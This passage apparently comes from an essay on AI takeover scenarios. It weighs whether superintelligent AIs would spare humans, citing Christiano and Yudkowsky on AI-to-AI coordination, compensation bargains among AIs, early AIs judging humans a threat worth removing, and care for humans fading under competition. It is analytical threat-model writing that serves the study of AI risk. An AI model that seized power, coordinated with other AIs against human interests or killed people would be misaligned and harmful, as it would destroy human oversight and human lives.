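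His other main exception is an industrial race between AIs that fail to coordinate. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose two AIs each expect to end up with half of everything. If one pauses for a month to spare the humans and the other doesn't, the one that pauses might end up with a tenth. It would lose 40% of everything, which slight care for humans could never justify. If both agree to pause, each still gets half of a total that is less than a billionth smaller. In this case coordination among AIs protects humans, even though humans have no part in the agreement, because it makes the loss from pausing small enough for slight care to justify.

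Humans could keep their habitat even if most of the AIs didn't care about them. Suppose Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences have equal shares, and only one cares about humans, enough to give up a millionth of its share. That is 50 billionths of the total, while all twenty together would lose less than one billionth from the delay. The AI that cares could compensate the other nineteen and still have most of that millionth left, much as the United States and Russia paid Canada and Japan to stop hunting seals at sea. But the agreement would have to be binding, or the others could take the compensation and go on building. If none of the twenty cared about humans, none would offer compensation, however well they coordinated.

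The early period might also last a long time. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that the first AIs as capable as humans might hold back from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, because they couldn't be sure it would serve their interests. Neither side would have an overwhelming advantage in those years, so the AIs might see humans as a threat worth removing. A weak AI would lose much less by killing most people than by losing a war to them. But humans would have more to bargain with while the AIs still needed their labour or feared their resistance.

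Slight care would also have to last until the AIs could make binding agreements. If AIs compete for resources and design their own successors, those that grab the most will leave the most successors, and slight concern for humans could fade over the generations. An AI that cared could keep its concern by competing as hard as the rest and putting off any kindness until it was secure. But if the competition had ruined the Earth by then, there might be no humans left to help.
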